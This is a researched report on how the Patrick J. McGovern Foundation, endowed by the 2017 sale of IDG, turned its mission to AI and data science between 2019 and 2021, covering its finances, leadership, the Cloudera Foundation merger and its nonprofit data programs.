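# How the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation turned to AI and data science, 2019–2021

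## The sale of IDG and the money it brought the foundation

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a Boston charity with about $1.5 billion in assets. It makes grants and runs technical programs in artificial intelligence and data science. Its money comes from International Data Group (IDG), the company Patrick J. McGovern (1937–2014) built, which published computer magazines and owned a market research firm. After his death, his estate held the company for the foundation's benefit until two Chinese buyers bought IDG in 2017. The foundation had about $1 million before the sale and more than $1 billion one year later.

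When IDG was sold, the foundation's stated purpose was neuroscience and information technology. By autumn 2020 it described itself as a foundation for AI, data science and society. The money from the sale is essential to explaining this change, because the foundation had almost no money to redirect before 2017.

### McGovern, his magazines and the brain

McGovern had been interested in the foundation's two fields, neuroscience and information technology, since his student days. He earned a life sciences degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1959, with a special interest in the nervous system. He also took computer science courses so that he could help develop computational models of neural networks, according to MIT News' *Patrick J. McGovern, Jr., Lore Harp McGovern commit $350 million to MIT*. Edmund Berkeley's book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* was an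 early influence. MIT Better World reports that fifty years after reading it, McGovern still cited its picture of computers as a means of "amplifying the human mind".

McGovern founded IDG in 1964 and launched the weekly *Computerworld* in 1967. By 2000 the company had started more than 290 computer magazines and newspapers in 80 countries, including *PC World*, and took in $2.56 billion a year. Its research arm, International Data Corporation (IDC), sold market analysis to the computer industry. In 2015 IDG had $3.8 billion in revenue and 13,200 employees, according to Forbes figures in Caixin Global's *China’s Oceanwide, IDG Capital to Buy U.S. Tech Publisher*. By then its publishing business was in steep decline as readers moved online, where advertising earned far less than in print, according to Darrow (2016) in *Trailblazing Tech Publisher IDG Puts Itself on the Block*. IDG's last American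 print magazine, *CIO*, went online-only in December 2015.

McGovern committed his largest gift in February 2000, when he and his wife, the technology entrepreneur Lore Harp McGovern, pledged $350 million to MIT for what became the McGovern Institute for Brain Research. The gift was to be spread over 20 years, though later accounts often say that the couple donated $350 million in 2000. McGovern explained in MIT News' *McGoverns commit $350 million to MIT for brain research institute* that they would give $5 million in the first year and raise the sum each year in line with an index of university costs. In the twentieth year they would add an endowment worth 20 times that year's gift. If costs rose 5% a year, the yearly gifts would add up to $165 million and the endowment would be about $250 million, for a total of $415 million. The $350 million figure assumed that costs would rise 4% a year.

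On that schedule, well over half the money would arrive around 2020, six years after McGovern's death. The plan was also to pay it through a separate body, the McGovern Institute Foundation. So although the MIT gift explains the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's first purpose, that foundation was not originally meant to pay it.

The McGovern Foundation had its purpose before the sale. Daily Research News' *IDG Pondering Sale Option* (2016) described it in January 2016 as focused on neuroscience and IT. The foundation had little money then. It paid $607,500 in grants in the year to June 2016, including $500,000 to the Tsinghua Education Foundation for research on higher brain function and brain disorders. Other recipients included a Californian ballet company and a few health and environmental groups.

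### How a private foundation works

A private foundation is a US charity that gets its money from one person, family or company and mostly makes grants to other organisations. It usually pays for its grants and running costs from an endowment, which is a pool of invested assets. Each year it files a tax return, Form 990-PF, that lists its assets, income, spending, grants and highest-paid people. US law makes these returns public, and the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* cover how a foundation must provide copies. If a foundation has published little about its finances, these returns are the best evidence available.

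The law also sets a minimum for spending. Under the payout rule, a private foundation must distribute about 5% of its investment assets a year. The McGovern Foundation's return for the year to June 2016, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces line by line, is small enough to follow by hand:

- The foundation held an average of $1,381,516 in cash over the year.
- It subtracted $20,723 as working money for its charitable activities, which left $1,360,793.
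- Five percent of that is $68,040, the least it had to distribute.
- It actually distributed $1,197,160.

A foundation that spends more than the legal minimum can count the excess, called a carryover, towards its minimum in any of the next five years. The McGovern Foundation ended that year with a carryover of $10.8 million, nearly all of it from the year before. For an endowment of $1.2 billion, the 5% minimum is roughly $60 million a year before any carryover.

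Until 2020 the foundation's fiscal year (FY) ran from July to June and was named for the year it ended, so FY2017 means July 2016 to June 2017. The foundation then used a six-month period from July to December 2020 to switch to calendar years, which it has used since.

### From the estate to the buyers

Many people expected IDG to be sold when McGovern died in March 2014, but no sale came for almost two years, during which a board of directors ran the company. Michael Friedenberg, who headed IDG's publishing arm, told the trade site MediaPost that McGovern had wanted the foundation to own the company (*China Oceanwide Diversifies Global Portfolio, Acquires IDG*).

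Sources disagree about whether that transfer happened. AVCJ, a journal on Asian private equity, wrote that McGovern's stake passed to the foundation, which then hired the bank Goldman Sachs to find a buyer. Daily Research News, citing the Boston Herald, reported that the estate owned IDG for the foundation's benefit. The foundation's FY2016 tax return supports the second account. On 30 June 2016, months after Goldman Sachs had started work, the foundation reported total assets of $1.04 million, almost all in savings, and no securities. Either the estate sold the company, or the shares moved to the foundation in the nine months before the sale closed.

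The estate probably did not own every share, either. When news of the possible sale broke, the editor of a Boston news site mentioned in Universal Hub's *Global publishing and consulting company in Framingham could be up for sale* that he still held shares from IDG's employee stock plan. The source is minor, but his shares mean that some of the sale price may have gone to current and former staff.

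The search became public in January 2016, when a former IDG executive tweeted about it. Darrow reported that insiders had told Fortune of four possible outcomes: an outright sale, a management buyout, an investment by venture capital firms, or no deal. The preference was to sell the company whole.

The eventual buyers had ties to IDG. In November 2016, Baker (2016) reported for Reuters, in *IDG in advanced talks to sell itself to Chinese buyout group*, that Hugo Shong was leading a group of Chinese investors in talks to buy the company. Shong chaired IDG's business in Greater China and had founded the venture capital firm IDG Capital in 1993 with IDG's backing. Baker's sources expected an obstacle in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel that reviews foreign purchases for national security risks and had already caused several large deals to collapse.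 IDC was the likely concern because it advised American technology companies on strategy and tracked their product shipments.

On 19 January 2017, IDG Capital and China Oceanwide, a Beijing conglomerate with large holdings in property and finance, announced an agreement to buy IDG and said that CFIUS had already cleared it. According to their joint press release, available as AIwire's *China Oceanwide and IDG Capital Announce Agreement to Acquire IDG* (2017), the proceeds would fund "a new foundation", which would "support neuroscience and IT for the benefit of humanity". This statement of purpose did not mention AI or data science.

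On 29 March 2017, the buyers announced that the sale had closed. According to Akin Gump, a law firm that advised IDG, China Oceanwide took 90% of the operating businesses (IDC and the publishing arm) and IDG Capital took 10%; IDG Capital also took control of the venture capital business, IDG Ventures, and Oceanwide became a minority shareholder in it.

A regulatory filing confirms the date and the 90% stake. Oceanwide was trying to buy the insurer Genworth and had to keep state regulators informed of its holdings, so its lawyer wrote to Virginia's commission in May 2017. The letter, *Supplement to Form A Statement Regarding the Acquisition of Control of Genworth* (Sorkin, 2017), names the 10% holder as Beijing Harmony Tianming Investment Center, a partnership unaffiliated with Oceanwide. The partnership is presumably a vehicle of IDG Capital, though Sorkin does not say so.

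### The price nobody disclosed

None of the parties published the price, and every figure in the press comes from anonymous sources. Baker's sources said in November 2016 that IDG had been seeking between $500 million and $1 billion and was now discussing more than $1 billion. In January the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal could approach $1 billion, according to Mingtiandi, a site on Asian property investment. After the announcement, the Journal put the price at under $1 billion, according to Media Mergers' *IDG Sold to Chinese Investors for Under $1 Billion*. A source close to the deal told Caixin Global that the $1 billion figure was unreliable and that the parties had agreed on a price for IDG Ventures but not yet for the rest of the company.

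*IDG eyes big data, mobile internet* (Yang, 2017) cited insiders at the closing who put the price between $500 million and $1 billion. IDG had reportedly been asking for the same range a year earlier, so the insiders' estimate may not be independent evidence. The most repeated figure, "under $1 billion", is not firm.

The foundation's receipts are much firmer, because the foundation had to report them to the tax authorities. These are the figures in ProPublica's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax returns:

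| Accounting period ending | Contributions received | Total assets at the end |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | $0 | $216 |
| June 2015 | $12.0 million | $2.3 million |
| June 2016 | $0 | $1.0 million |
| June 2017 | $1,151.0 million | $944.6 million |
| June 2018 | $217.8 million | $1,213.4 million |
| June 2019 | $4.6 million | $1,269.5 million |
| June 2020 | $0 | $1,274.9 million |
| December 2020 (half-year) | $0 | $1,473.6 million |

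Assets at June 2017 are lower than that year's contributions because the foundation paid out $217 million in the same year.

The foundation received about $1.37 billion in total in FY2017 and FY2018. That is over a third more than the reported price of all of IDG, even before deducting advisers' fees, taxes and the employees' shares, so the usual account is wrong or incomplete.

Most likely, the press figure covered only part of the deal. Media Mergers, relaying the Journal's report, gave the figure of under $1 billion as China Oceanwide's payment. Oceanwide was mainly buying the operating businesses, while IDG Capital was buying the venture arm, for which Caixin Global's source described a separate price. The venture arm was valuable. IDG had invested in a string of venture funds as a limited partner, meaning an investor who puts in money but does not manage the fund. In June 2017, three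 months after the closing, IDG Capital resold stakes in at least seven of those funds for nearly $600 million, and AVCJ reported that it had acquired the stakes as part of the IDG purchase. Together, nearly $600 million and just under $1 billion would cover $1.37 billion with room for costs.

No document confirms this inference. IDG Capital may have received a different amount for the stakes in June than it paid for them in March. The Journal may also have meant the whole deal and been wrong.

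Other assets in the estate could also account for some of the gap. Forbes put McGovern's fortune at $5.1 billion in September 2013, six months before he died, but much of that was presumably an estimate of IDG's value, and the 2017 sale suggests that any such estimate was far too high. In 2021 Oceanwide sold IDG to the investment firm Blackstone at an enterprise value of $1.3 billion, according to Mintz, the law firm that advised IDG. That figure is only a rough guide to what the operating businesses were worth in 2017, because enterprise value counts a company's debt as well as its shares and four years had passed. Still, it makes a 2017 price near $1 billion more plausible than one near $500 million.

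ProPublica's summaries do not name the donor. InfluenceWatch, a critical watchdog, attributes the foundation's founding gift to McGovern's estate, and the timing fits, since $1.151 billion arrived in the fiscal year that ended three months after the sale closed. The round sum also suggests cash transfers, because a block of shares in a private company would rarely be worth an exact number of millions.

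### Three founding dates and two sizes

The dates given for the foundation's origin refer to different events. The 2017 press release called the foundation new, some accounts say it was established in 2015, and the tax authorities have had it on record since 1990.

The foundation existed as a legal entity long before it received its endowment in 2017. Its tax-exempt ruling dates from March 1990, according to the official data in 501c3 Lookup's *The Patrick J McGovern Foundation Inc*. In the last years of McGovern's life it was a shell. It took in $1,000 in FY2012 and nothing in the next two years, and spent $906 in total over the three years. In FY2015, the first full fiscal year after his death, it received $12 million, began paying its directors and started spending substantial sums, which is probably why some sources give 2015 as its founding date.

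The foundation received its endowment in 2017 and had held it for less than three years at the end of 2019. It therefore had no decades-long tradition of neuroscience work to abandon when it turned to AI.

Descriptions from 2020 put the foundation's size at $1.2 billion and those from 2021 put it at $1.5 billion, but the difference did not come from a new gift. The $1.2 billion figure best fits the balance in June 2018 ($1.21 billion) and was already a little low by June 2020 ($1.27 billion). By December 2020 total assets had reached $1.47 billion, although the foundation had received no contributions in those six months and reported only $103,473 in total revenue.

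The foundation's net assets, meaning assets minus debts, were $1,267 million at the end of June 2020. Its expenses exceeded its revenue by $19 million over the next half-year, which should have left $1,248 million, but it reported $1,466 million. The $218 million difference almost certainly comes from unsold investments that had risen in value. Form 990-PF leaves such gains out of revenue and adds them directly to net assets, and share prices climbed steeply in the second half of 2020. The gain also raised the minimum the foundation must legally pay out, because under the payout rule an extra $200 million in investments adds about $10 million a year.

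## What the foundation said about its new mission

The foundation first publicly presented AI as its mission in autumn 2020. It had funded AI prizes and meetings since 2018, but it still described its fields as neuroscience and information technology, as IDG's buyers had described them in January 2017.

### AI as one topic among several, 2017–2020

Devex, a news site for the aid industry, still has an early mission statement online in its profile *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation*. The foundation aimed to improve lives "through neuroscience research and information technology", and it hoped for cures for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and schizophrenia. The statement mentions AI once, as an example of a technology that could improve life on Earth, and lists big data with imaging and DNA sequencing as tools for brain research.

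Resource Watch's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation*, which looks like a later version of the profile, still gives neuroscience and IT as the two focus areas. But all the topics it lists fall under IT: "artificial intelligence for social good", climate change, and the United Nations' development goals. Neither profile has a date, so their order is a guess.

The earliest dated evidence of the foundation's interest in AI is from 2018, when MIT Solve, an MIT program that backs entrepreneurs working on social problems, announced a $100,000 Artificial Intelligence for the Betterment of Humanity Prize with the foundation's support. Four ventures received it, and one of them was to get another $100,000 in May 2019. In September 2019 MIT Solve announced a second AI prize, worth $200,000 with $300,000 to follow, from the foundation and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief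 executive Eric Schmidt. These sums are small for a foundation with more than $1.2 billion, and they are evidence of an interest in AI but not of a new mission.

The foundation also sponsored the Aspen Institute's roundtable on AI in February 2019. *Leaders Envision New Metrics, Governance and Accountability for Artificial Intelligence* (Gloria, 2019) summarises the participants' suggestions. These included review boards with non-expert members for AI systems that affect particular communities, more diversity among the people who design AI, and more technical expertise in Congress. The foundation later took up similar themes.

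Vilas Dhar, one of the foundation's trustees, went to another meeting that year, "AI + Philanthropy: Better Giving in the Data Age", at the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre in Bellagio, Italy. Dhar later recalled settling on two goals there. One was to involve civil society, meaning nonprofits and other groups outside business and government, not only foundations that already worked on technology. The other was to help nonprofits use data and AI themselves, because money alone would not be enough. These goals are very close to the program the foundation announced in 2021. But Dhar gave this account in 2023, and people tend to remember their old ideas as closer to their current ones than they were.

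Dhar published some of this argument in September 2019 in *How AI Can Promote Social Good*, written with Hala Hanna of MIT Solve (Hanna and Dhar, 2019). They argued that AI could improve billions of lives if it served the people most in need "rather than fattening the bottom line" of businesses. Dhar signed as a trustee of the foundation. They wrote about the two organisations' joint support for AI entrepreneurs and did not say that the foundation had changed its purpose. No public statement from 2019 appears to give AI as the foundation's mission.

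In July 2020, the foundation backed an AI project on the pandemic. According to the foundation's *New Global Alliance Takes On Complex COVID-19 Data*, the project would build a decision-making tool for governments and international bodies. The tool would first be used to trace infections through mobility data, find false information, and locate the marginalised areas that the pandemic's indirect effects had hit hardest. Dhar, still a trustee, talked about helping researchers share data but did not connect the project to any wider AI mission either.

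Even Dhar's biographies on the sites of institutes that study AI's effects on society still used the older description of the foundation. *Vilas Dhar*, a page from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes the foundation as doing good through "information technology and science". The Berggruen Institute's *Vilas Dhar* describes it as "focused on advancing neuroscience and technology for good". Both pages now give his title as president, but the text still calls him a trustee, so most of it probably dates from before his promotion.

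### The announcement of autumn 2020

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced its new mission together with its first president, Dhar, who would lead a "new vision of AI and data for good". It called itself "one of the first foundations exclusively committed to AI, data science and society", and promised $60–65 million a year for technology for good. It planned to hire its own AI and data science experts and give its partners access to these tools. It wanted to bring academics, activists and government together to work out ethical frameworks for them.

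The exact day of the announcement is uncertain because neither the foundation's copy nor the one on the trade site Novus Light is dated. In it, the foundation said some of its COVID-19 grants came from "last fiscal year", which ended on 30 June 2020, so the announcement came after that. It also came after the July release on the pandemic project, which still listed Dhar only as a trustee.

"Exclusively" was too strong a word, because the foundation was describing its intended direction and not all of its grants fit it yet. In the same announcement, the foundation said it had given more than $280 million since 2015 "in neuroscience and information technology". It also continued to support brain research. On its page *The McGovern Institute for Brain Research*, from 2020 or later, the foundation said it was committed to neuroscience and listed recent MIT projects it supported, including a three-year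 study of why people want to punish others.

Still, the mission statement had changed. The copy in Novus Light ends with a self-description, missing from the foundation's own page, that calls the foundation "dedicated to advancing artificial intelligence and data science solutions" for a thriving, equitable and sustainable future. It does not mention neuroscience, which came first in the 2017 statement.

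Later accounts can make the change look older than it was. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How A.I. Could Solve Humanity's Biggest Problems* (2024) put the foundation's grants "for projects related to data science" at $411 million since 2017. That total probably includes many grants that the foundation classified in 2020 as neuroscience and IT.

### January 2021 and the Global AI Action Alliance

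The foundation turned the mission into a program on 28 January 2021. In the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation commits $40M to advancing AI and data for good* (2021), it made three commitments:

- **Grants.** It would give $40 million to nonprofits that use AI and data, and to groups working on AI ethics and on how to look after people's data.
- **A consultancy.** Its own technical staff would help nonprofits improve their data maturity, meaning how well they can collect, clean, analyse and act on their data. They would also build examples of AI for the public good.
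- **Convening.** It would work with universities and groups such as Code.org and AI4All to bring more people, especially marginalised people, into discussions about AI.

The most prominent part of the convening work was the Global AI Action Alliance, launched the same day by the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meetings. The alliance brought together over 100 companies, governments, international organisations, nonprofits and academics, according to the forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021). Dhar chaired its steering committee with Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM. The foundation granted the alliance $500,000, according to ETCentric's *World Economic Forum Introduces Global AI Action Alliance* (2021).

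The organisers thought AI already had plenty of ethical principles. More than 175 organisations had proposed some, and the Forum complained in its launch release, available from Finextra as *World Economic Forum launches global alliance for responsible AI*, that the result was fragmented. The alliance was supposed to turn principles into practical tools. Its plans included a certification mark for responsible AI systems, exchanges between legislators in different countries, and work on reducing bias. IBM offered to share its internal procedures for reviewing AI projects. Cheney (2021) reported in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation* that Dhar wanted to see concrete projects within the first year.

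The two chairs had different reasons to be there. Krishna told the launch panel that AI could unlock $14 trillion in economic value but that a lack of trust stood in the way. For a company that sells AI, ethics is partly a way to win over customers, and the Forum's stated aim was also to speed up adoption. Dhar told Cheney that the work should start from a social problem, with products then built to solve it. These aims are compatible up to a point, but they conflict when the best answer for a community is to use less AI, or none. An alliance for faster adoption is a poor place to argue for that, though the steering committee did include people from outside the industry, such as the heads of UNICEF and the International Trade Union Confederation.

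### Continuity with McGovern, or a new purpose?

The foundation presented its new mission as McGovern's own vision. Its undated *About Us* page, which includes the new mission, places AI and data science "at the intersection of information technology and neuroscience" and calls them the future that McGovern had always envisioned. In *President's Message*, Dhar likewise described the foundation's work as continuing McGovern's support for the two fields.

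Some evidence supports this. McGovern's student interest in neural networks is related to AI, because artificial neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, began as simplified models of brain cells. A program to help nonprofits use computers fits his career in computer publishing reasonably well. The early mission statement also mentioned AI.

But the intersection of two fields excludes most of the work in each. A foundation for AI and data science has no particular reason to pay for Alzheimer's research that doesn't involve AI, which a neuroscience foundation can fund. Data science also fits the description poorly, since most of what a nonprofit does with its data, such as cleaning up donor records or mapping floods, doesn't draw on neuroscience. The goals differ too, since McGovern's largest gift was for understanding the brain, while the 2021 program was for giving nonprofits better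 tools and more influence over technology.

The purpose was mostly new, though it grew out of the IT half of the old one. The foundation used the phrase "new vision" in the headline of its 2020 announcement, while MIT's president, Rafael Reif, called it a "renewed vision" in his endorsement.

### The case for AI in the hands of civil society

The foundation's usual phrases were "AI for good", "data for good" and "tech for good". Dhar explained the thinking behind them most fully in August 2021 on a University of Illinois podcast, The Grainger College of Engineering's *Engineering for Good with Vilas Dhar* (2021). His argument has four steps.

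The foundation's new mission starts from the claim that AI can do a great deal of good. One example was ISeeChange, a platform where residents report problems such as flooded streets and AI combines the reports into recommendations for city governments. Another project uses language processing to build working models of Indigenous languages, which may have only 50 or 100 native speakers left. Hanna and Dhar had earlier pointed to Crisis Text Line, a counselling service that analyses incoming text messages to find the people at greatest risk. The service found that the word "ibuprofen" correlated strongly with attempts at self-harm, so it moved messages containing the word up the queue for human volunteers.

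These examples make the claim plausible, but they are hand-picked, and some come from the foundation's portfolio. Crisis Text Line was a grantee, as Hanna and Dhar disclosed, and ISeeChange was one of the four winners of the 2018 prize. Dhar gave no evidence of how often such projects work or what they achieve for the money.

Dhar also argued that too few people control the technology. In the January 2021 announcement he warned of a future in which "control remains in the hands of a few to benefit the elite". He was gentler at the alliance's launch that day, where Cheney quoted him as saying that AI was not necessarily in the wrong hands but was "in too few hands". He repeated the point in Illinois. In his view, technology companies have done impressive work, but their decisions now affect everyone, so other people should take part in them. This complaint is milder than the one he and Hanna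 made in 2019, when they wrote that AI tools were largely in the hands of institutions "that focus on profit before purpose". Adding decision-makers may fix the problem if there are too few of them, but it may change very little if the problem is the profit motive.

Dhar then argued that nonprofits lack the tools that companies have. He said society has given engineers "great, gleaming, shining tools" and given the people working on hunger and climate change "plastic shovels and plastic hammers". The gap was probably real, since few charities could afford a data science team. It is less clear that tools were what most of them needed. Inside Philanthropy, a news site on grantmaking, pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Science Are Top of Mind* (2021) that grantseekers most often just need money to run services and pay staff.

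Dhar concluded that philanthropy should give civil society both the tools and a say in how AI develops. He thought foundations hold a public trust and should supply technical expertise as well as money. A foundation can provide tools by hiring engineers and lending them out, but giving civil society a say is harder because companies and governments make the decisions. Dhar mentioned several ways to gain influence, including new bodies to audit algorithms, open-source software that outsiders can inspect, and a program to teach new members of Congress about technology. He was lukewarm about regulation and thought governments might do more through research funding. When the host suggested that the foundation had moved beyond white papers and policy recommendations, Dhar agreed and said the urgent task was to get tools to people quickly.

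Dhar did not address the obvious objection that the foundation itself gives a few people control over a lot of resources. Its trustees decide which groups get money and technical help, so they have some influence over who speaks for civil society. That does not make his argument wrong, but a say in decisions that depends on a private foundation's support is not the same as democratic control.

### The risks the foundation named

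Hanna and Dhar wrote about bias in 2019, noting that an algorithm is only as good as its training data. In the Illinois interview, Dhar added concerns about accountability, transparency, and whether people can explain and audit what a system does. He did not expect anyone to solve these problems permanently, and thought developers should return to them with every new deployment. He was also unsure what rights people should have over data about themselves, and whether to treat the issue as a matter of privacy, a kind of property, or something that needs a new legal idea. His largest worry was the concentration of money, opportunity and power.

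The foundation's statements from 2020 and 2021 do not mention the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI and be unable to correct or stop it. Inside Philanthropy opened its April 2021 article on the foundation by noting that some people saw AI and data science as "dire threats to human existence", then turned to bias, privacy, and the social media algorithms that had contributed to political polarisation and violence.

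Dhar, who called himself a "tech optimist", replied that philanthropy must pay close attention to the potential pitfalls. He wanted to bring civil society into the conversation so that technology companies and governments would not make the decisions alone. Involving civil society is a reasonable response to worries about bias or privacy, because the people affected often know things that developers do not. It does much less to address the worry about human existence, because a representative group of people could still build a system that none of them can control.

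Dhar later addressed existential risk from AI more directly, and was dismissive. In 2023 he wrote that society should rethink governance instead of trying to predict every way AI might create existential risks. In January 2024 he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that "the existential risk crowd" was often "very self-interested" and had taken over the public conversation. He named Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. He made these remarks after ChatGPT had made the subject much more prominent, so they are weak evidence of what he thought in 2021.

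## Leadership, hiring and the Cloudera merger

In autumn 2020 the foundation promised to build its own expertise in AI and data science. Its tax return for the year to June 2020 lists no technical staff. The first data specialist on its returns came from another charity, the Cloudera Foundation, which merged into the McGovern Foundation in spring 2021.

### From a family board to a paid chief executive

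Three members of McGovern's family ran the foundation in FY2016. Elizabeth McGovern was president and clerk, Patrick McGovern III was treasurer, and Laurette Verbinski was vice president. Each received $50,000, and the return lists no employees.

Vilas Dhar and Suzanne DiBianca joined the board in FY2017, apparently just as the money arrived from the sale of IDG, which closed on 29 March. According to ProPublica, each received $12,500 that year and $50,000 the next, so they had probably served about three months by the end of June 2017. But people named McGovern or Verbinski hold three of the five board seats in every later return that names the trustees, so the foundation could not have turned to AI without support from at least one of them.

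Dhar had degrees in biomedical engineering and computer science from the University of Illinois, and later earned degrees in law and public administration. He had founded a nonprofit incubator and a public interest law firm, according to a biography from the National Center for Family Philanthropy. As a trustee, he chaired the audit and investment committees at different times. According to Siviq, the foundation reported that he worked 20 hours a week, which is a lot for a board member.

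Melinda Cantor, the foundation's first paid chief executive, is listed as executive director in FY2019 and FY2020. She received $173,077 in the first year and $454,327 in the second. The first figure is exactly 20 weeks' pay at a salary of $450,000, so she probably started in February 2019. The foundation had already backed its first AI prize by then. It listed no employees in FY2018 and only Cantor in FY2019, so the early interest in AI probably came from the trustees.

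Dhar took over around September 2020. In a November 2021 interview for the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Family Philanthropy Speaks*, he said he was going into his 14th month. Cantor's exact departure date is unclear because ProPublica lists no names for the half-year to December 2020. The foundation paid its officers and trustees $708,466 in those six months, about $97,000 more than half the 2021 total. Since Dhar was president for only part of that time, the extra may have been Cantor's last salary or a departure payment.

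Dhar was the foundation's first full-time president. The foundation called him its "inaugural president", but Elizabeth McGovern had held the title from FY2015 to FY2018, and Cantor had already run the staff. Dhar received $822,516 in 2021, 81% more than Cantor had in her only full year. He also kept his seat on the board, while Cantor was never a trustee.

### Who the foundation employed

Besides its officers and trustees, a private foundation has to name only its five highest-paid employees. These are the posts the McGovern Foundation listed:

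| Period | Chief executive | Five highest-paid employees | Lowest pay among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2020 | Cantor | Heads of finance and communications, grants manager, executive assistant, culture and values manager | $61,979 |
| 2021 | Dhar | Vice presidents for operations and for data, heads of communications and of people, controller | $163,223 |
| 2022 | Dhar | Vice presidents for operations and for data, directors of data solutions, of direct data services and of the president's office | $184,441 |

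In FY2020, the foundation's best-paid employees held jobs that any grantmaker needs to fill. By 2022, three of the five best-paid employees worked on data. The lowest salary among the best-paid employees also nearly tripled between FY2020 and 2022, which suggests a much larger senior staff.

The list can also omit employees. Hazem Mahmoud, an engineer at the Cloudera Foundation, earned $226,699 there in 2020 but appears on the McGovern Foundation's list only from 2022. If he moved with the merger, eight months' pay at his old salary would have been about $151,000, too little to make the 2021 list. The foundation could also have employed junior data staff in 2020 who weren't listed. But the lowest-paid employee on the FY2020 list earned $61,979, so an experienced, full-time data scientist would almost certainly have been on it.

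### The merger with the Cloudera Foundation

Cloudera, a Silicon Valley company that sells data software, set up its foundation in 2017. Claudia Juech, the foundation's first chief executive, had spent ten years at the Rockefeller Foundation. Under her, the Cloudera Foundation gave nonprofits grants, software and help from its own engineers.

In *Letter from President Vilas Dhar*, Dhar traced the merger to a conference on responsible AI in Bellagio, where he and Juech talked for hours on a walk. He wrote in spring 2021 that they had met more than a year earlier, so the conference was probably the 2019 meeting at which, he later recalled, he settled on his goals. The two foundations' leaders then held more talks. When the McGovern Foundation promised a consultancy in January 2021, it may already have expected Juech's team to run it.

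The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Cloudera Foundation signed their merger agreement on 30 March 2021. The McGovern Foundation announced that it would take over the Cloudera Foundation's staff, its $9 million endowment and $3 million of existing grants, which were commitments to nonprofits rather than income. The McGovern Foundation mainly gained a team and a tested way of working, since the endowment was about 0.6% of its own $1.5 billion.

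The Cloudera Foundation's 2020 return, in ProPublica's *Cloudera Foundation Inc*, lists a small team of Juech and five employees: two engineers, two program managers and an assistant. The foundation also had a reason to want a richer partner. Its net assets had fallen from $14.4 million at the end of 2018 to $9.0 million at the end of 2020. In 2020 it had $3.7 million in expenses and received only $369,372 in contributions, so at that rate its money would have run out in less than three years.

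Mergers between foundations are rare, and Venable (2021), the law firm that advised the McGovern Foundation, called this one "novel". Dhar told the National Center for Family Philanthropy that the two sides had found no legal templates and had to design the process themselves. He thought their shared purpose had made it easy to combine the staffs, though he said this about six months after the merger, which is early to judge.

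Notes on the McGovern Foundation's website date the merger to April 2021, but the money was transferred on 6 May. According to Siviq, the Cloudera Foundation's final return describes a statutory merger, in which one organisation legally absorbs another, and a transfer of $7,359,257 in cash. The transfer was smaller than the advertised $9 million because the Cloudera Foundation had spent about $2.1 million since January, including $1.3 million in grants.

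The McGovern Foundation received $20.9 million in contributions in 2021. If that total includes the Cloudera money, the merger accounts for about 35% of it, and the other $13.5 million came from donors whom ProPublica does not name. The foundation received another $15.9 million in 2022, so it evidently had another source, perhaps McGovern's estate or family.

### What the Data and Society program did

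Juech became vice president of the new Data and Society program, which offered three services. Accelerators were short projects in which a nonprofit tested one idea with its data. Multi-year partnerships aimed to improve how a whole organisation used data. Public workshops shared the lessons with a wider audience.

The Cloudera Foundation had launched the accelerator a month before the merger agreement. Juech and Japra (2021) explained why in *Accelerating the Use of Data for Equality*. Many of the more than 300 nonprofits they had talked to had a hunch about their data but no way to test it. They had also begun to worry that their minimum standards for data maturity excluded the groups closest to the communities they served. For the first round, they considered nearly 60 organisations working on racial equity and social justice, and chose five.

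Each of the five grantees was to get about eight months of technical help, a $75,000 grant and a place to analyse large datasets, according to the Cloudera Foundation's *Foundation Announces Inaugural Data4Change Accelerator Grants* (2021). One planned to use machine learning to find factory farms in satellite images. Another, the Urban Displacement Project, wanted to extract the causes and outcomes of evictions from millions of pages of court records.

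One of the longer projects was a partnership with Terre des hommes, a Swiss children's charity. The charity had built a tablet app for clinics in Burkina Faso that guides health workers through a World Health Organization protocol for examining children under five. By January 2020 the charity had records of more than 5 million consultations. According to Intelligent CIO, the Cloudera Foundation awarded it $640,000 to make more use of those records.

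*How we're improving healthcare for children in Burkina Faso* (Valkenburg and Merzouki, 2020) described two goals: to catch health workers' common errors as they happened, and to predict outbreaks by combining the records with data on things like the weather and refugee camps. Most of the first year went into understanding and cleaning the data. The app had changed over time, more regions had joined, and interruptions in funding had left gaps in the records.

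The team then scored how unusual each consultation was compared with all the others. A single score means little, but a health worker whose scores form an unusual pattern may be making mistakes. The pattern could also come from a real local problem, such as malnutrition, so human experts had to investigate the causes. The team had already traced some patterns to typical input errors.

Valkenburg and Merzouki, who worked on the project, said it was too early to call the project a success or failure. The charity had started work on the app in 2009, ten years before the partnership, so the app itself was not the Cloudera Foundation's achievement. Juech (2020), in *Data projects secret to success is not the algorithm*, gave most of the credit to the charity's long relationship with the government and to designing the app with the people who would use it. After the merger, Terre des hommes listed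 the McGovern Foundation as a partner that provided expertise and tools for analysing its data.

In TechTarget's *Cloudera Foundation merger to bring AI and data to nonprofits*, industry analyst Alan Pelz-Sharpe agreed that nonprofits were falling behind technically and thought the merger made sense. But companies such as Google and Microsoft were already building AI into ordinary office software, and cheap or free tools were plentiful. He thought the program would be valuable if it taught nontechnical staff to use such tools, though it was "not clear exactly how they would do so". The program's approach was partly to lend engineers to nonprofits, which helps those nonprofits but is hard to extend to many others.

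### How many nonprofits it reached

The McGovern Foundation aimed to serve up to 100 nonprofits and gave no deadline. In the merger announcement, it said that the Cloudera Foundation had piloted its approach with seven organisations, but Dhar's letter listed eight. Three were Terre des hommes, AidData and the Urban Institute. The other five were the accelerator groups chosen that February, and only one of them, Women's World Banking, was ready to start then, so both numbers overstate how much testing had taken place.

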